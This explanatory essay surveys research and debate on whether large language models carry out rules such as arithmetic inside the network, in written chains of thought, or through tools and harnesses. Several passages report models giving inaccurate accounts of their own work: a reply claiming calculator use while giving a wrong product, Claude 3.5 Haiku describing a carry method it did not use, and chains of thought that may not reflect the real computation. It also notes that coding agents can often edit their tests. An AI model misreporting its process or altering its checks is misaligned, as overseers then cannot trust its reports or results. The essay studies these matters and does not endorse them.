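# Do Large Language Models Carry Out Rules Themselves, or Do Tools and Harnesses Do It for Them?

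## What it means to carry out a rule, and where a model could do it

A large language model is a computer program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Training sets billions of numbers, called weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Nobody writes the rules of arithmetic or logic into those weights, yet the models now multiply long numbers, write working software and prove theorems. Much of that work consists of steps that follow fixed rules. Researchers still disagreed in mid-2026 about whether the model carries out those steps itself or programs attached to it do, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

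### How a model produces text

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way to build that vocabulary. The method starts with single characters, merges the two neighbors that occur together most often in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Numbers are tokenized the same way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000. That model therefore receives "347" as one symbol, not as the separate digits 3, 4 and 7.

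Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the list at one position use information from the lists at earlier positions, and a small neural network then transforms each list separately. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and unlike the weights, they differ for every input. The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many operations can follow one another in a single pass.

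The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, that result is part of its input on every later pass, just like a number in the user's question.

In 2022 Wei, Wang and colleagues used this loop in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked solutions in front of a question, and the model wrote out its own steps before answering. They called this intermediate text a chain of thought. One question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Without worked solutions in the prompt, the model answered 27. With them, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. They thought one advantage was that a problem with more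 steps gets more text, and so more computation. Since OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs, to produce reasoning models. These models write long chains of thought without any worked examples. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes them as models that "show their working".

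A model can also write text that other software treats as a command. A tool is an outside program that the model calls with such a command, such as a search engine, an interpreter for the programming language Python, or Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the program and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. The harness may also supply prompts and memory, repeat failed attempts, or have several copies of the model work together. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the best current systems work partly because ordinary software often guides and verifies their outputs.

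### One multiplication in three places

A rule could therefore run in the model's activations, in the text the model writes, or in an outside program. The product 347 × 28 = 9,716 can come from any of the three.

Suppose a user asks for the product and nothing else. The model has no room for notes, so any partial results have to exist as activations. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the school method in a form that a network could follow. Count the digits of both numbers from the right, starting at 0, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. For position $k$ of the answer, multiply every pair of digits whose positions add up to $k$, sum the products, and add the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the position before:

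$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor$$

The last digit of the total $\hat{c}_k$ is the answer digit $c_k$, and the rest is the next carry. For 347 × 28 the totals are 56, 51, 37 and 9, which give the digits 6, 1, 7 and 9 from right to left. The leading 9 depends, through the carries, on every pair of digits, yet a model writing the answer in ordinary notation has to produce it first. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network on written steps and gradually removed them. The network then multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, storing products of digit pairs in its activations and fetching them later. The same kind of network, trained only on questions and answers, stayed below 1%. Because their network learned a single task, the result shows that multiplication in the activations is possible,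 but not whether a general-purpose model does it.

A model that is allowed to write out steps before answering can calculate 347 × 28 by writing 347 × 20 = 6,940, then 347 × 8 = 2,776, then 6,940 + 2,776 = 9,716. The activations still have to get each line right, but each line is an easier problem, and the text holds the intermediate results. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) imagines a man who can only add single digits with a carry but has a scratchpad. He works out 3 × 4 by repeated addition and 34 × 27 by a nested version of the same routine. With enough paper, he can multiply numbers of any size without doing anything more complex in his head.

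With a tool, the model writes a line of Python, `print(347 * 28)`, the interpreter returns 9716, and the model copies the number into its reply. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) describes the result as coming back "without the network performing the reasoning itself". The network still has to recognize that the question calls for a product, choose the right numbers and write a valid expression. If it chooses the wrong numbers, the answer will be wrong even though Python multiplies them correctly. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, an analysis of when chains of thought help, calls these two parts of a solution planning and execution.

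The wording of a reply is a poor guide to whether the model or a tool did the calculation. When Baptista and colleagues asked a model for 378 × 64, one output included the phrase "using a calculator" and gave the result as 24,048. A working calculator would have returned 24,192, so the phrase was predicted text like the rest of the reply. A commercial product can also call a tool without showing the user, and Bai and colleagues caution that some proprietary models that do solve long multiplications may rely on tools.

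People divide the work in much the same way. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought* (1986), the cognitive scientists Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues observed that few people, if any, can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer, but anyone who has been to school can write one number under the other and see that a 6 goes below the 3 and the 2. Writing the 6 makes the next step easy to see. On their account, people are good at recognizing patterns and poor at logic as such, and they manage formal reasoning by turning a hard problem into a series of easy acts of recognition on paper. They thought people do mental arithmetic mostly by imagining the paper. A calculator carries out the steps too, though its user still has to know what to enter. Few would conclude that someone who uses paper or a calculator cannot multiply, but a teacher testing what a pupil can do unaided takes the calculator away.

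### Why a right answer is not enough

Carrying out a rule means applying a fixed procedure step by step so that the answer is right for any valid input, including inputs with new contents or sizes. A heuristic is a learned shortcut that gives the right answer for some inputs without running the full procedure, so both can give the same answer on any one problem.

Rounding 347 up to 350 suggests that 347 × 28 is a little under 9,800, probably between 9,700 and 9,800. The last digits, 7 and 8, mean that the product ends in 6. Casting out nines shows that the product leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 9. The only number between 9,700 and 9,800 that meets both conditions is 9,716, so someone could find the product without multiplying the two numbers. With ten-digit numbers, the same clues would leave millions of candidates.

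Nikankin and colleagues describe something similar in Llama3-8B. One neuron (a single number among the model's activations) becomes strongly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Given 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158, as do other neurons that respond to other patterns in the two numbers. No single neuron does the subtraction, but together they can raise the score of the right answer enough for the model to choose it.

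Even when an answer comes from a real procedure, we can't tell from the answer which procedure produced it. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, distinguish long multiplication digit by digit, splitting one factor (300 × 28 + 47 × 28 = 8,400 + 1,316), and rounding with a correction (350 × 28 − 3 × 28 = 9,800 − 84). For 347 × 28, all three give 9,716. A faulty chain of thought can also lead to the right number. Wei and colleagues checked 50 correct answers by hand and found that two were right by coincidence.

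### Three tests

Psychologists faced this problem with people long before language models existed. In *The case for rules in reasoning*, Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992) proposed eight criteria for deciding whether a person uses abstract rules, arguing against colleagues who thought that people mostly compare new cases with remembered ones. The same person can also do both. *Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes how people who practice a task come to remember answers that they used to compute. For language models, most of the useful evidence bears on one of three questions: what range of inputs the model answers correctly, whether intermediate values affect its answers, and what its errors look like.

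A rule should keep giving right answers on new or larger inputs. Balter and colleagues note that anyone who can do 47 × 36 by long multiplication can also do 89 × 67, but a language model may get the first right and the second wrong. They measure the difficulty of a product by its load, the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits. For 347 × 28 that is 5 × 5 = 25, and for two four-digit numbers without zeros it is 64. On typed numerals, the curves they fitted for six models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, fall to 50% accuracy at loads between about 51 and 74. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to degrade only around 360, the load for two ten-digit numbers with one zero each. It also wrote at least ten times as much text as the others.

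A system can follow a rule and still become less accurate as calculations get longer, because it may make occasional errors. If each elementary step fails independently with probability $p$, a calculation of $N$ steps is correct with probability $(1-p)^N$. A system that makes an error on 1% of steps therefore gets about 90% of ten-step problems right and about 37% of hundred-step problems. A much steeper decline is evidence against rule-following, as is repeated failure on easy problems alongside success on hard ones.

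The second test is whether the model computes intermediate values and its answer depends on them. Researchers look for these values in the activations by training a probe, a simple formula that tries to read off a value such as the running totals 56, 51 and 37. Bai and colleagues could read such totals far more accurately from the network that had learned to multiply than from the one that had failed. But a network may hold a number that it never uses, so interventions, which change a value and check whether the answer changes with it, give stronger evidence. Nikankin and colleagues ran their model on "21 + 17 =", saved the activations, and inserted them one component at a time into a run on "226 − 68 =". A component mattered if this lowered the probability of 158, the answer to the second problem, or raised that of 38, the answer to the first.

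The same experiment works on written steps. If someone changes the line 347 × 8 = 2,776 to 347 × 8 = 2,876 and the model then answers 9,816, the answer depends on that line. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted mathematical errors into the chains of thought of 13 models. The small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy, and larger ones lost less. The result for the larger models is hard to interpret, because a model that notices the error and recomputes gets the same final score as one that never used the line. Less has to be inferred when a model uses a tool, because the harness can record every call and returned value.

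Errors are the third source of evidence. A system that follows a procedure imperfectly should make slips that someone can locate. When Baptista and colleagues asked a model for 473 × 45, it wrote both partial products correctly, 2,365 and 18,920, but got one digit wrong when adding them, giving 21,385 instead of 21,285. They later gave the same model detailed instructions for multiplying digit by digit. It then got four products right but gave 6,128 for 874 × 25, when the correct answer is 21,850. That error is much harder to trace to a single slip.

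Errors should also be no more frequent on rare numbers than on common ones, because long multiplication works the same way on both. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* cites evidence that language models' accuracy in arithmetic correlates with how often the numbers occur in their training text, and takes this to support the view that the models merely repeat patterns. The correlation alone seems too weak for that conclusion, because small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. A fair comparison has to vary how common the numbers are while keeping the difficulty constant.

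A model can pass these tests in one setting and fail them in another. For example, it may multiply correctly when it writes out the steps but not when it has to answer immediately. It could also combine exact computation and heuristics within a single answer. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of how models judge which of two quantities is larger, found that heuristics described their behavior well, but its methods cannot rule out exact computation alongside heuristics in the same model.

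## Four answers and who gives them

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that language models now solve hard problems. Quanta Magazine interviewed researchers on both sides in 2026, and none of them denied it. They disagree about the cause. Some think the network has learned procedures and runs them in its activations. Others think the procedure runs in the written chain of thought. A third group thinks there is no procedure and the model reproduces patterns from its training. A fourth credits ordinary software outside the network.

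### Learned procedures in the activations

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, however it does so. A network that has to complete thousands of different sums could memorize each one, or it could learn to add, which may use less of its limited capacity and also works on sums it has never seen. Interpretability researchers, who examine a network's activations to find out what it computes, argue that training can produce real procedures, such as one for addition.

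The clearest case is a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add numbers that wrap around after a maximum, like the hours on a clock. Without being told how, the network learned to represent each number as an angle and to add by combining rotations, a method that works for every pair of numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team make a similar case for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that when it names the capital of the state containing Dallas, activations that represent Texas help produce the answer, Austin, although the model never writes "Texas".

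The computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez, a strong advocate of symbolic methods, acknowledges in *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that theorems show neural networks can carry out various forms of logical reasoning. The usual proof matches the stable states of a network with the conclusions of a particular logic. It does not show what a language model learns from text.

Every word a model writes comes from its activations, whichever account of reasoning is right, so the position is trivial unless it means that the activations carry out a general procedure. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B would not count as one. Someone can believe that interpretability will settle the question and still expect it to find mostly shortcuts.

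### Rules carried out in writing

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps the cups hundreds of times. Each swap is easy to follow, but the swaps have to be followed in order. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no network with a fixed number of layers can track the ball through an arbitrarily long series of swaps in a single forward pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can track the ball if the number of tokens it may write grows in proportion to the number of swaps. With longer chains of tokens, it can solve any problem that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time, which roughly means that the running time doesn't explode as the problem grows.

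On this view, the activations apply a rule once, to the current line, and the model repeats the rule by writing line after line, so it needs no outside program. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, stressed this when one of the company's models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In a post quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), he called the model a next-word prediction machine with "no tools no nothing". In 2026 Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether Lean had checked OpenAI's new proof on the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. He replied that the model reasons like a human, and "when humans reason, we don't use Lean".

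Neither the theorems nor Bubeck's remarks show that models carry out rules by writing out the steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A model without tools may also reach its answer without depending on what it wrote. Merrill told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful, and he co-wrote a study in which strings of dots could replace readable steps. Even if the answer depends on the chain, the chain could mean something other than what a human reader takes from it.

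Outsiders have little chance to check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' raw chains of thought private. OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

### Learned patterns that resemble reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, thinks reasoning models mostly have not learned the algorithms their chains of thought appear to follow. His working hypothesis, he told Quanta Magazine, is "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. On this account, a model has absorbed many worked solutions. Given a new problem, it writes text that makes the continuation of a similar solution more probable, and so produces a plausible result. Kambhampati compares this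 to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where related words may help even if they don't form an argument.

Part of his argument is about training. Accurately describing one's reasoning before giving a solution is harder than guessing the solution, and he sees no reason why a language model would learn the harder task. His hypothesis would also explain why the models have improved so steadily in mathematics and programming. A computer can check whether a proof is correct or a program runs, so developers can reward good results without requiring the model to apply any general method.

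If he is right, models should fail on problems covered by the same rule but very different from their training examples. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported such failures in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), where reasoning models solved small versions of puzzles but failed on larger ones. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial letter puzzles, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models' written steps went wrong when a problem differed from the training examples in kind, length or format. Zhao, Tan and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data, and that its apparent logic weakens as problems differ more from that data.

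Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong. He attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have the problem. Kambhampati's hypothesis is compatible with improvements in models, because more examples and better rewards would extend the range over which imitation works. This makes it hard to refute, since any success can be counted as retrieval from a larger memory. It becomes testable once someone says in advance how far from the training examples a model should fail. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, proposes as a standard that a system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

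### Symbolic tools and harnesses

For decades, most programs that reasoned did so by applying explicit rules to symbols, as a chess program or a database does. This is called symbolic AI, and systems that combine it with neural networks are called neurosymbolic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for such combinations since the 1990s. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he writes that neural networks learn well but generalize poorly, while symbolic systems generalize well but don't learn. For example, anyone who has the equation y = 3x + 2 can calculate y for any x, but a network that has seen only examples of x and y may go wrong outside their range.

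Marcus concludes that pure language models can't reliably apply algorithms and that symbolic tools often make up for this. He thinks the industry has quietly accepted this view, since OpenAI's o3 can call a Python interpreter and xAI's Grok 4 did much better on a difficult exam with tools than without. He sees further support in Apple's puzzle results, where the models failed when they weren't allowed to solve the puzzles by running code.

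Prominent researchers object to building hybrids at all. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared them to putting electricity into a gas engine instead of building an electric car. Scientific American reports that Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks adding a more hand-crafted, symbolic element "is probably a mistake". But these objections are about the best way to build AI, and Marcus could be wrong about that and still be right that Python does the arithmetic when o3 calls it.

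D'Avila Garcez gives a more technical reason for wanting symbols. A network computes with continuous numbers, and small errors accumulate as it feeds its own output back in. A chain of thought may therefore solve one problem and fail on a very similar one. A system with the explicit rules "A implies B", "B implies C" and "C implies D" can apply them in sequence any number of times without accumulating such errors, though the rules themselves may be wrong. He prefers to extract rules from a partly trained network, reason with them, and build the results back into the network before training it further. This would place some of the rules inside the network, so his position overlaps with the idea of learned procedures in the activations. He also accepts hybrids in which a separate program, such as a proof assistant, checks a language model's outputs.

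Kambhampati, Valmeekam, Guan and others proposed a hybrid of this second sort in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The language model guesses a plan for a given problem, and a set of critics examines it. Some critics are symbolic programs that check hard requirements. If a robot has to move a block, for example, a critic checks that no other block is on top of it. Others judge softer qualities such as style, and may themselves be language models. The critics' objections go back into the prompt, and the model guesses again until the critics accept a plan or the attempts run out.

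LLM-Modulo guarantees that any plan it accepts meets the hard requirements, as long as the critics' description of the problem is correct. It can't guarantee that the model will ever guess a good plan. Kambhampati says explicitly that the model supplies ideas and that the rules that make an answer trustworthy run outside it.

### What the code around Claude does

Marcus's boldest example is Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and changing software with its Claude models. Its source code became public on March 31, 2026, through a packaging mistake. Within two weeks, Marcus declared in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) that the leak proved his point. He wrote that the product's "kernel" was print.ts, which was 3,167 lines long, much of it one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He took this to be classical symbolic pattern matching,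 which he said Anthropic had chosen because a language model was too erratic for the job. He attributed Claude Code's quality to the combination of symbolic code and a language model, not to scale.

The same figures appear in *The Snake That Ate Itself* (2026), an attack on Anthropic's engineering that treats the 3,167 lines as a single overgrown function. It repeats one programmer's list of what the function contains: the loop that runs the agent, the response to a user's interrupt key, rate limits, login to Amazon's cloud service, plugin loading, switching between models, and recovery after an interruption. *Inside Claude Code*, a map of the source files, describes print.ts as the code for the mode in which another program operates Claude Code without the usual screen. The loop in print.ts sorts incoming messages by type, so that an "interrupt" message aborts the current turn and a "set_model"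 message changes the model. These are IF-THEN rules for handling messages, and none of those listed helps to find a bug in a user's program.

It is also unclear whether print.ts is the center of the product. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) locates the main loop in another file, query.ts. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the core as a simple loop that calls the model, runs tools and repeats.

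Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix some failing tests, an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The harness sends the model the request and descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a command to run the tests. The harness checks whether the command needs the user's permission, executes it and adds the output to the text the model reads. The model reads the error messages, asks for the relevant files, writes a change to the code and runs the tests again. This loop stops when the model replies without calling a tool. The loop follows the same few rules whatever the bug is, and the model chooses the files, commands and changes.

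Most of the remaining code manages this process. On their project page, Liu and colleagues classify only 1.6% of the code as "AI decision logic" and the rest as infrastructure for permissions, context, tools and error recovery. Marcus has cited Claude Code's 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code as evidence for his view. But lines of code are a poor measure of what does the reasoning, partly because they leave out the model's billions of weights.

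*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for programming, and concludes that most of the code in the commercial-scale systems serves safety, user experience and extensions. In one of them, OpenCode, about three fifths of the non-test code is for its screens and other ways of connecting to it. The smallest harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines and one tool, yet its developers report results in the same range as those of far larger systems. Those results come from different models and dates, so they show that a harness can be small but not that its design is unimportant.

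Some of the code does affect whether the work comes out right. Barbaste and colleagues describe how Claude Code runs tool calls at the same time only if they are marked as safe, which applies to reading files but not to editing them. Two other harnesses also have rules of this kind. OpenHands detects five ways in which an agent can get stuck, such as repeating an action that keeps failing, and Hermes can overrule the model's decision to stop. These rules catch mistakes that a model makes in any project, and they contain nothing about the particular problem.

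D'Avila Garcez calls an agent neurosymbolic when its network writes a program and a computer then executes it. Being written in a programming language isn't enough, he points out, because people program ordinary neural networks in Python too. Claude Code meets this definition, though not because of print.ts. The exact rules that apply to a user's problem run in compilers, test suites and scripts that the model writes as it works. These tools give weaker guarantees than the critics in LLM-Modulo, because tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, and the model can often edit the tests.

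### The model writes the program

Marcus also makes this better argument, writing that when a model calls code, "you are asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work". The usual reply is that the model decided which program to write. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, tells users that when its guide describes Claude as choosing or deciding, "it's the model doing the reasoning". Teaching material from the University of Virginia is blunter: "The harness doesn't make Claude smart".

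The model can even write the code that coordinates the work. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a feature of Claude's developer toolkit that lets the model write a script to direct up to 1,000 helper agents, 16 at a time, and store their intermediate results in variables. A conventional program then directs the language models, but a language model wrote that program. A language model may also have written the harness. *The Snake That Ate Itself* reports that Boris Cherny, the lead engineer of Claude Code, said in March 2026 that Claude Code had written 100% of its own code, but criticizes Anthropic for never defining the percentage. If Cherny is right, a neural network wrote the nested conditions that Marcus considers classical AI.

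But writing a rule down is different from following it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Many programmers can write a short program that solves it for any number of disks, but would lose their place if they had to make a thousand moves by hand. Similarly, a model that writes the correct program has shown that it can express the rule, but not whether it could carry out the rule without the program. Marcus's bet is about this second ability.

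Marcus accepts that the model plays a part in this. In his essay on o3 and Grok 4, he wrote that the network that writes the code depends heavily on similarity to its training examples, so the code can be astonishingly good in familiar cases and flawed in unfamiliar ones. Asked in May 2026 why he saw AI companies' current use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools as a failure, Marcus (2026) answered on X that he didn't. He called the trend an absolute vindication of his view that such tools "have to be part of the solution". But he considers Claude Code's symbolic part a mess and hybrids in general only a starting point.

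"Part of the solution" is a modest claim that nearly everyone who uses a coding agent could accept. Marcus usually argues for more. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), he assigns pattern recognition to neural networks and has classical techniques help with planning and reasoning. His example is a robot system from Tufts University in which a symbolic planner helps solve the Tower of Hanoi. Claude Code nearly reverses these roles, because the network makes the plan and conventional software carries it out. Its success therefore supports hybrids in general but gives little support to the division of labor Marcus recommends.

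He may still be right that Claude Code works so well because of its symbolic parts, in the sense that the same model would do much worse without them. Reading the source code can't settle this. Testing it requires changing the harness while keeping the model, or the reverse, and even then the two are hard to separate because some developers train a model further for a particular harness. OpenAI, for example, offered GPT-5.3 and a separate GPT-5.3-Codex, as Raschka notes in *Components of A Coding Agent*.

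### Which answers can be true together

Most of these claims are compatible. Even a model that carries out a rule by writing out the steps needs some reliable computation inside the network, because its activations produce every line. One model might run short procedures in its activations, write out longer ones, and call Python when writing would take too long. It might also have learned a real procedure for addition but only shortcuts for comparing quantities.

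The pattern-matching view fits well with the case for symbolic tools. Kambhampati holds both views, and wants external critics because he doesn't trust the model to check its own plans. Marcus also cites the Apple and "mirage" papers as reasons to build hybrids. But someone can hold one view without the other, since a model that can follow a rule in writing may still be faster, cheaper and more accurate with a calculator.

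The main disagreement is about a model that works alone on a long problem, with enough room to write. If its written steps carry out a rule, it should succeed on sizes it has never seen, apart from occasional slips, which is what Bubeck expects from current models. If the steps imitate examples, it should fail once the problem goes far enough beyond them, even with more room, which is what Kambhampati and Marcus expect, at least in general. Few of the people involved have said what they expect in other situations, but their positions, taken strictly, imply different results in each. "Silent answers" here are those a model gives without writing any steps.

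| | Learned procedures in the activations | Rules carried out in writing | Learned patterns | Symbolic tools and harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Activations** | Contain the intermediate values of a general procedure, and changing these changes the answer | Do enough to get the next line right; longer-lasting results are in the text | Contain heuristics and associations with similar examples | Need only select a tool and its inputs |
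| **Silent answers** | Correct on new inputs if the procedure fits into one forward pass | Correct on short problems, wrong when the problem needs too many steps in a row | Correct on familiar problems, wrong on rare or reworded ones | Unreliable wherever the problem calls for an exact algorithm |
| **Long problems** | Failure once the steps no longer fit into one pass, unless the model writes | Gradual decline as occasional slips add up | Sharp decline beyond the sizes seen in training, even with room to write | Decline without tools, little or none when a program does the repetitive steps |
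| **Removal of tools** | Little loss on problems that fit into one pass | Little loss if the model has room to write | Large loss where a tool had replaced or checked the model's guesses | Large loss on anything that calls for an algorithm |
| **Longer budgets** | Little gain on problems that already fit into one pass | Steady gains while the problem needs more steps | Gains while more text brings up better matches, then none | Gains mainly when a tool checks the extra attempts |

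## What has been found inside the network

Most researchers who look for intermediate values in a model's activations study arithmetic or short chains of facts, because in those tasks they know in advance which values to expect.

### Reading an activation and changing it

An intervention can show whether a model uses a value that a probe has found. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) ran GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, on "Please calculate 78 + 62 =". They intervened at the last token by replacing the output of one attention layer with that layer's output from a run on "Please calculate 78 − 62 =". The prompts differ only in the sign, so any effect on the answer has to come from information about the sign. In layer 14, the replacement cut the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%.

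A drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because damage to almost any part of a network makes its answers worse. Researchers therefore compare the drop with the effect of a random change of the same size. Correctly predicting a specific new answer is stronger evidence. If researchers replace the activations for 62 with those for 93 and the model then answers 171, it has used the inserted number.

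Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use part of its network because changing that part has little effect. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google that writes numbers one digit at a time. In a late layer they found 22 directions that control the answers to small additions and subtractions. A direction is a fixed pattern across the activations, which researchers can strengthen or weaken without changing the rest. Nine of these directions mostly determine the next digit the model writes. The other 13 also encode the number, but they looked unused because changing them alone produced the intended new answer in at most 6.4% of cases. Juan and colleagues then set the nine directions to one number, such as 52, and the 13 to another with the same first digit, such as 57. In 69% of these trials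 the model wrote the number set in the 13 directions. Those directions had stored the second digit for later use, which means that the model had worked out the whole number before writing any of it.

### Adding by rotation

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a tiny one-layer network that added two numbers from 0 to 112, starting again from 0 whenever the sum reached 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorized those pairs and failed on the rest. After much longer training it also got the rest right, and they wanted to know what had changed.

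The network had come to represent each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. To add two numbers, it has to add their angles, but it holds only the cosines and sines. Two identities from school trigonometry solve this:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For example, finding the time seven hours after 8 o'clock on a twelve-hour clock means adding angles of 240° and 210°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which correspond to 90°, or 3 o'clock.

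The network then gives every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the right answer. With a single value of $k$, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network adds up the scores from five values of $k$, which widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. The network failed when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from its output, but removing all the others did no harm.

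This passes the tests for carrying out a rule, because the method works for every pair, including those the network never saw in training, and the answers depend on the intermediate values the method requires. But the network only added numbers, and it could not take a number above 112 as input. A language model learns from text in which sums are rare and mostly small, so its training is less likely to produce such a tidy solution.

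### Shortcuts or trigonometry

Nikankin and colleagues found no single method of this kind in Llama3-8B. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is part of a large collection they called a "bag of heuristics". Some neurons in it respond to a range of values, some to the remainder after division by a certain number, some to patterns of digits, and some to problems where both numbers are the same. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) recount in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that disabling the arithmetic neurons ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves many of its other abilities comparatively intact.

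Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied three mid-sized models, including Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Nikankin's model. All three represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line that encodes the number's size with circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. They argue that the models add by turning the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a + b$, much as Nanda's network combined rotations. They could not isolate the exact operations that do this.

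The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A number's last digit determines its place on the circle of ten, so a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be responding to a position on that circle, and a neuron for results between 150 and 180 could be responding to a position on the line. How the sum gets onto the circle is still disputed. The model has a procedure if one operation puts it there for all inputs, but a collection of heuristics if hundreds of neurons each handle some of the cases and their combined output merely looks circular.

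The answer may also differ from model to model. Juan and colleagues intervened on only the 11 directions most closely aligned with such circles. This recovered 84% of the effect of changing all the directions that control the model's answer in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B. Trigonometry therefore explains much more about how Llama represents results than about how Gemma does.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths through the network to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at about 92. The other looks only at the last digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the sum must end in 5. The model combines these results to get 95. When asked how it got this answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing the 5 and carrying the 1. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare this mismatch to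 the fictitious explanations that people often give of their own mental processes.

Each path is a heuristic, since neither could find 95 by itself, but combining them is sound. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum and the last digit is right, only one number fits. Lindsey and colleagues also found the activations for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" in texts without a plus sign, where a memorized list of sums would not help. In one example, the model had to work out the year in which a volume of a journal appeared.

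### Carrying the one

With longer numbers, a model that writes its answer from left to right needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce that carry.

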